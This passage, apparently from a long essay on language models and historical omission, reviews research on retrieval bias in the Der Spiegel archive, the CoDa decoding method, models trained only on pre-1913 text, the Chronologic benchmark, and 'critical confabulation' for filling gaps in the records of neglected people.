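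Gonzalez Garcia and Weilbach (2023), in *If the Sources Could Talk*, measured the effect of retrieval with 86 scholarly books, many of them on Irish and Cuban migration, and 40 questions that the books could answer. GPT-3.5 answered 75 per cent correctly on its own and 82.5 per cent when given eight passages from the books, a gain of only three questions. A smaller model, XGen, improved from 75 to 87.5 per cent with four passages but fell back to 80 with eight. On the ten factual questions, another small model, Falcon, dropped from 60 to 20 per cent with eight passages. Retrieval usually helped, but extra text could make a weak model less accurate. All these models are long out of date, and the books were clean, modern prose. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Robust Multilingual Document Question Answering* (2025) points out that most retrieval research has used clean web text, while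 scans of old documents are full of errors.

### Searches that miss a decade

Retrieval can also create omissions. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) show how in *HistoRAG*, using 102,189 articles that the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. Their software represents each passage as a list of numbers that approximates its meaning, then fetches the passages closest to the query. In the 1950s the magazine often called a computer an *Elektronenhirn*, or "electronic brain". By the 1970s it wrote *Computer* or *EDV*, the German abbreviation for electronic data processing.

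When the researchers searched with words typical of the 1970s, 72 per cent of the passages they retrieved came from that decade and none came from the 1950s. A historian using today's vocabulary could therefore miss the years when Germans first argued about computers. Combining the vocabulary of all three decades gave each decade roughly its share of the results, but the years 1950 to 1954 supplied only 4.2 per cent of them, despite making up 10.9 per cent of the collection. Ordinary keyword search was also skewed, with over 61 per cent of its results from the 1970s.

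Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann address this by dividing the period into windows of, say, five years and fetching the same number of passages from each. The added passages match the query less closely on average than those they replace (a similarity of 0.703 versus 0.753), but they let the historian see the whole period. A second tool, trained on the magazine's text, suggests related words. Given "Computer", it suggested *Elektronenhirne*, which occurs only 16 times in the collection.

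Unlike most of the remedies, both tools help people who do not know exactly what they are missing. To use the windows, a historian only has to know that the early years matter. But the windows work because every article has a date. Someone looking for strikers' accounts of the shooting at Varn could reserve places for them only if the catalogue recorded who had been on strike.

The researchers also searched readers' letters for hopes and fears about automation. Search by meaning found 134 items, only 21 of which were among the 163 that a keyword search had found. A language model, applying criteria written by the historians, rated 26 of the other 113 as clearly relevant. Those 26 letters used words such as "rationalisation" and "unemployment" instead of naming computers. But search by meaning missed 142 of the keyword results, and a preliminary check suggested that most of those were relevant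 too. If an archive replaced its keyword search with a chatbot, users could therefore find some new documents but no longer find others that are relevant.

### Strengthening a rare fact as the model writes

Sometimes a model has learned the rare fact but writes a more common one. Zhang and colleagues, who formulated the law of knowledge overshadowing, designed CoDa for these cases. It changes decoding, the step where software turns a model's probabilities into words, and requires no further training.

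Suppose that the prompt is "In 1831 the weavers of Tolm rose against the grain tax, and the rising ended in". CoDa masks parts of the prompt in turn and compares the model's predictions with and without them, to detect whether it is giving too little weight to a word such as "Tolm". If so, the software gives each plausible next word a new score:

score = log *p*(word | full prompt) − log *p*(word | masked prompt)

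Suppose the full prompt gives "amnesty" a probability of 0.60 and "massacre" 0.30, while the prompt without "Tolm" gives them 0.90 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding would favour "amnesty". But including "Tolm" makes "massacre" six times as likely and "amnesty" less likely. With natural logarithms, "massacre" scores about 1.8 and "amnesty" about −0.4, so CoDa selects "massacre". CoDa considers only words that are at least a hundredth as likely as the most likely word. Without that rule, a nonsensical word could get the highest score because its probability had risen from almost nothing to slightly more. A separate adjustment handles words that are plausible only with the full prompt.

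Zhang and colleagues emphasise gains of 27.9, 18.3 and 13.1 percentage points, each the best result for its test.

| Test | Model | Correct with ordinary decoding | Correct with CoDa | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing in synthetic statements | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| Passages that contradict what the model learned (NQ-Swap) | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |
| Familiar proverbs with an unfamiliar ending (MemoTrap) | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |

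CoDa beat all the alternatives the researchers tried, including asking the model to reason step by step. But with CoDa, answers were still wrong more than half the time on all three tests in the table, and scores on other parts of MemoTrap improved by as little as 5.5 points. Both models are small and old, and none of the tests is about real history.

CoDa also became less effective as the frequent statements outnumbered the rare one by a wider margin, so it is likely to help least with the most neglected events. It cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. It also needs a relevant word in the prompt to strengthen, and a question about the weavers' revolts of 1831 that does not name Tolm lacks one.

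### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on old text is meant to remove the hindsight of later writers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The corpus includes Harvard's scanned books and small collections such as parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

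Post-training could easily have reintroduced present-day influences, because developers usually use answers written by living people or current models. Luo and colleagues instead built the example answers from passages published before the cutoff. Each answer could use only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

Some later text still passed the filter, and the model could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to later volumes of long-running serials, which the library had dated by the year each serial began. They found such leaks for under 1 per cent of the later events they tested.

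TypewriterLM recalled earlier events poorly. Its best version gave the right year and some further correct information for only 6.2 per cent of 576 events from before 1913. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a later cutoff, did so for 34.5 per cent of 719 events. However, the events came from Wikipedia timelines, and the researchers kept only those that a current Google model could date correctly, so the test measures recall of events that are well known today. It could not detect whether a period model recalls events that later writers dropped, which would be of more interest to anyone looking for omitted history.

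A model trained only on text from before the First World War cannot present the diplomacy of 1907 as leading up to it. It would still reproduce the narratives people preferred in 1907 and the period's omissions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sources centre on the United States and Britain and are all in English. Such a model also lacks all the work historians have since done to recover neglected people. Trouillot's account of Colonel Sans Souci dates from 1995, so a model trained on text up to 1913 would have only what earlier writers had thought worth printing about him.

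Training a model from scratch is also expensive, so researchers have tested whether an ordinary model can imitate period prose instead. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A separate program estimated when each continuation had been written. The estimates for GPT-4o clustered in the twenty-first century, and giving it 20 examples of period prose instead of one did not help. Further training on period passages worked much better and cost as little as $29.50 in one experiment. Yet when experts were asked to pick the genuine passage out of four, they chose it 56 per cent of the time and the further-trained model's version 30 per cent.

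Newer models are better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. A typical question asks for a passage that a particular kind of writer, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, might have written. The paper scored the models in two ways, which produced almost opposite rankings.

The first method measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the genuine historical answer than to false or anachronistic ones. Talkie-1930 scored highest in every category. On tasks that require a written passage, it ranked the genuine answer above the others 24.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. The comparison covers only models with public weights, because researchers can rarely obtain the necessary probabilities from commercial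 systems.

In the second method, models write freely and another model compares their answers with genuine and false ones. On a scale where genuine passages average 90, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on the writing tasks, the best version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0. GPT-6 Astra's writing usually sounds as if it comes from within about four years of the target date. But these models still exaggerate whatever seems most old-fashioned. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people would not, and their women are too pious.

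A model can therefore write convincingly in the style of 1880 without having learned which opinions were common then. For research on the past, the probabilities a model assigns may matter more than its prose, and no model yet assigns them well. Underwood and colleagues deliberately included books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. But they warn that published writing mostly represents elite experience, so a model could score perfectly and still be of little use for studying people who never published.

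### Inventing what the record lacks

Search and training cannot recover history when no document survives. The American scholar Saidiya Hartman faced this problem in writing about enslaved women, and in 2008 proposed "critical fabulation". In this method, a writer uses the surviving fragments to imagine what might have happened, while making clear which parts are speculation and describing the conditions that kept the person out of the record. Hartman argues that a history restricted to documented facts repeats the choices of those who controlled the documents.

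*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models, whose tendency to invent plausible details is normally a fault. The researchers took a collection of Black writing that includes interviews, letters and trial transcripts, and removed documents that also appeared in the public training data of the OLMo-2 models. They then selected 156 people who were rare or absent in that data and used a language model to turn the documents about each person into a timeline, typically of six events. They hid one event at a time, gave the date range and asked 18 models to fill the gap.

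Software marked an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the hidden event. GPT-5-chat did best, with 59.7 per cent, when the prompt also gave the type of event that was missing. OLMo-2-7B reached 58.8 per cent with another prompt, but most models stayed below 50 per cent. On average, models did best on a person's roles, such as a job or position (44.8 per cent), and worst on thoughts and opinions (24.9 per cent), which a reader of Hartman might most want to recover.

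The scores are only a rough guide. One person's judgements set the threshold for similarity, and an answer can resemble an event without getting its details right. The researchers could check OLMo-2's training data but not GPT-5's, so GPT-5, the best model, may have seen some of the documents. A more serious problem is that the test can be scored only because a document records the hidden event. If the best model did equally well on events that nobody recorded, about two in five of its answers would be wrong, and there would be no document to show which ones.

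Adding a likely event may also be a mistake. If a model fills every gap with what usually happened to people of that kind, the account of a neglected person's life becomes more typical, much as the revolt at Tolm gets the ending of the revolt at Brenn. Sui and colleagues want models to offer several possibilities for scholars to assess, and they plan safeguards and records of provenance so that the method does not add to the harm done by archives.

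The strongest objection is that invented lives may enter the record as fact. A historian can label a passage as speculation, but others may copy it without the label, and a web crawler may then collect the copy for the next training corpus. The soldier's words in the false diary of Setsuko S. lost their attribution in much the same way. The danger is smaller if a guess is used only to suggest where to look. GPT-6.2 Astra's proposal that Chabot had drawn the sketchbook was useful because it led to a diary that could confirm or refute it, but no such diary exists for most of Hartman's subjects.

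### Asking for the missing perspective

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for another point of view. For example, one question in *Chronologic* is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum on education. A British commission of 1882 had credited Macaulay. Both accounts are in print, and the description of the writer determines which one the model should give.

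Underwood and colleagues tested whether such descriptions matter by giving GPT-5.4 the same questions with descriptions of the wrong writers. Its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores on the other tasks fell by 6 or 7 points, so the model was using the descriptions. But the test compared right descriptions with wrong ones, so it does not measure how much a user gains by requesting a perspective instead of asking an ordinary question. A request for "the Victorian view" can also produce a caricature, since Victorians disagreed with each other as much as people do now.

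Another option is to ask in a different language. If answers are independent, the rates in Guey and colleagues' study of disputed inventions imply that a person who asks about the invention of radio once in Russian and once in another language has a 92 per cent chance of seeing Popov's name, compared with 73 per cent for asking twice in languages other than Russian. Some of the study's questions already named Popov, so the chances would be lower for someone who asks only who invented the radio. The method also fails for some claimants, such as Romania's Paulescu.

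All these requests depend on the user knowing roughly what is missing, as Waddington did with Indigenous forestry. A person who has never heard of Popov has no reason to ask in Russian. Users could ask more generally what an answer leaves out, but models might respond with trivial or invented omissions, as they did when Sand asked for sources. Researchers could test this by comparing the responses with lists of essential events that historians drew up beforehand.

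Developers could take over some of the work by having a chatbot answer a historical question in several languages and show the user where the answers differ. An English reader would then learn of Popov without looking for him. This would not recover Setsuko's diary, which is not online in any language.
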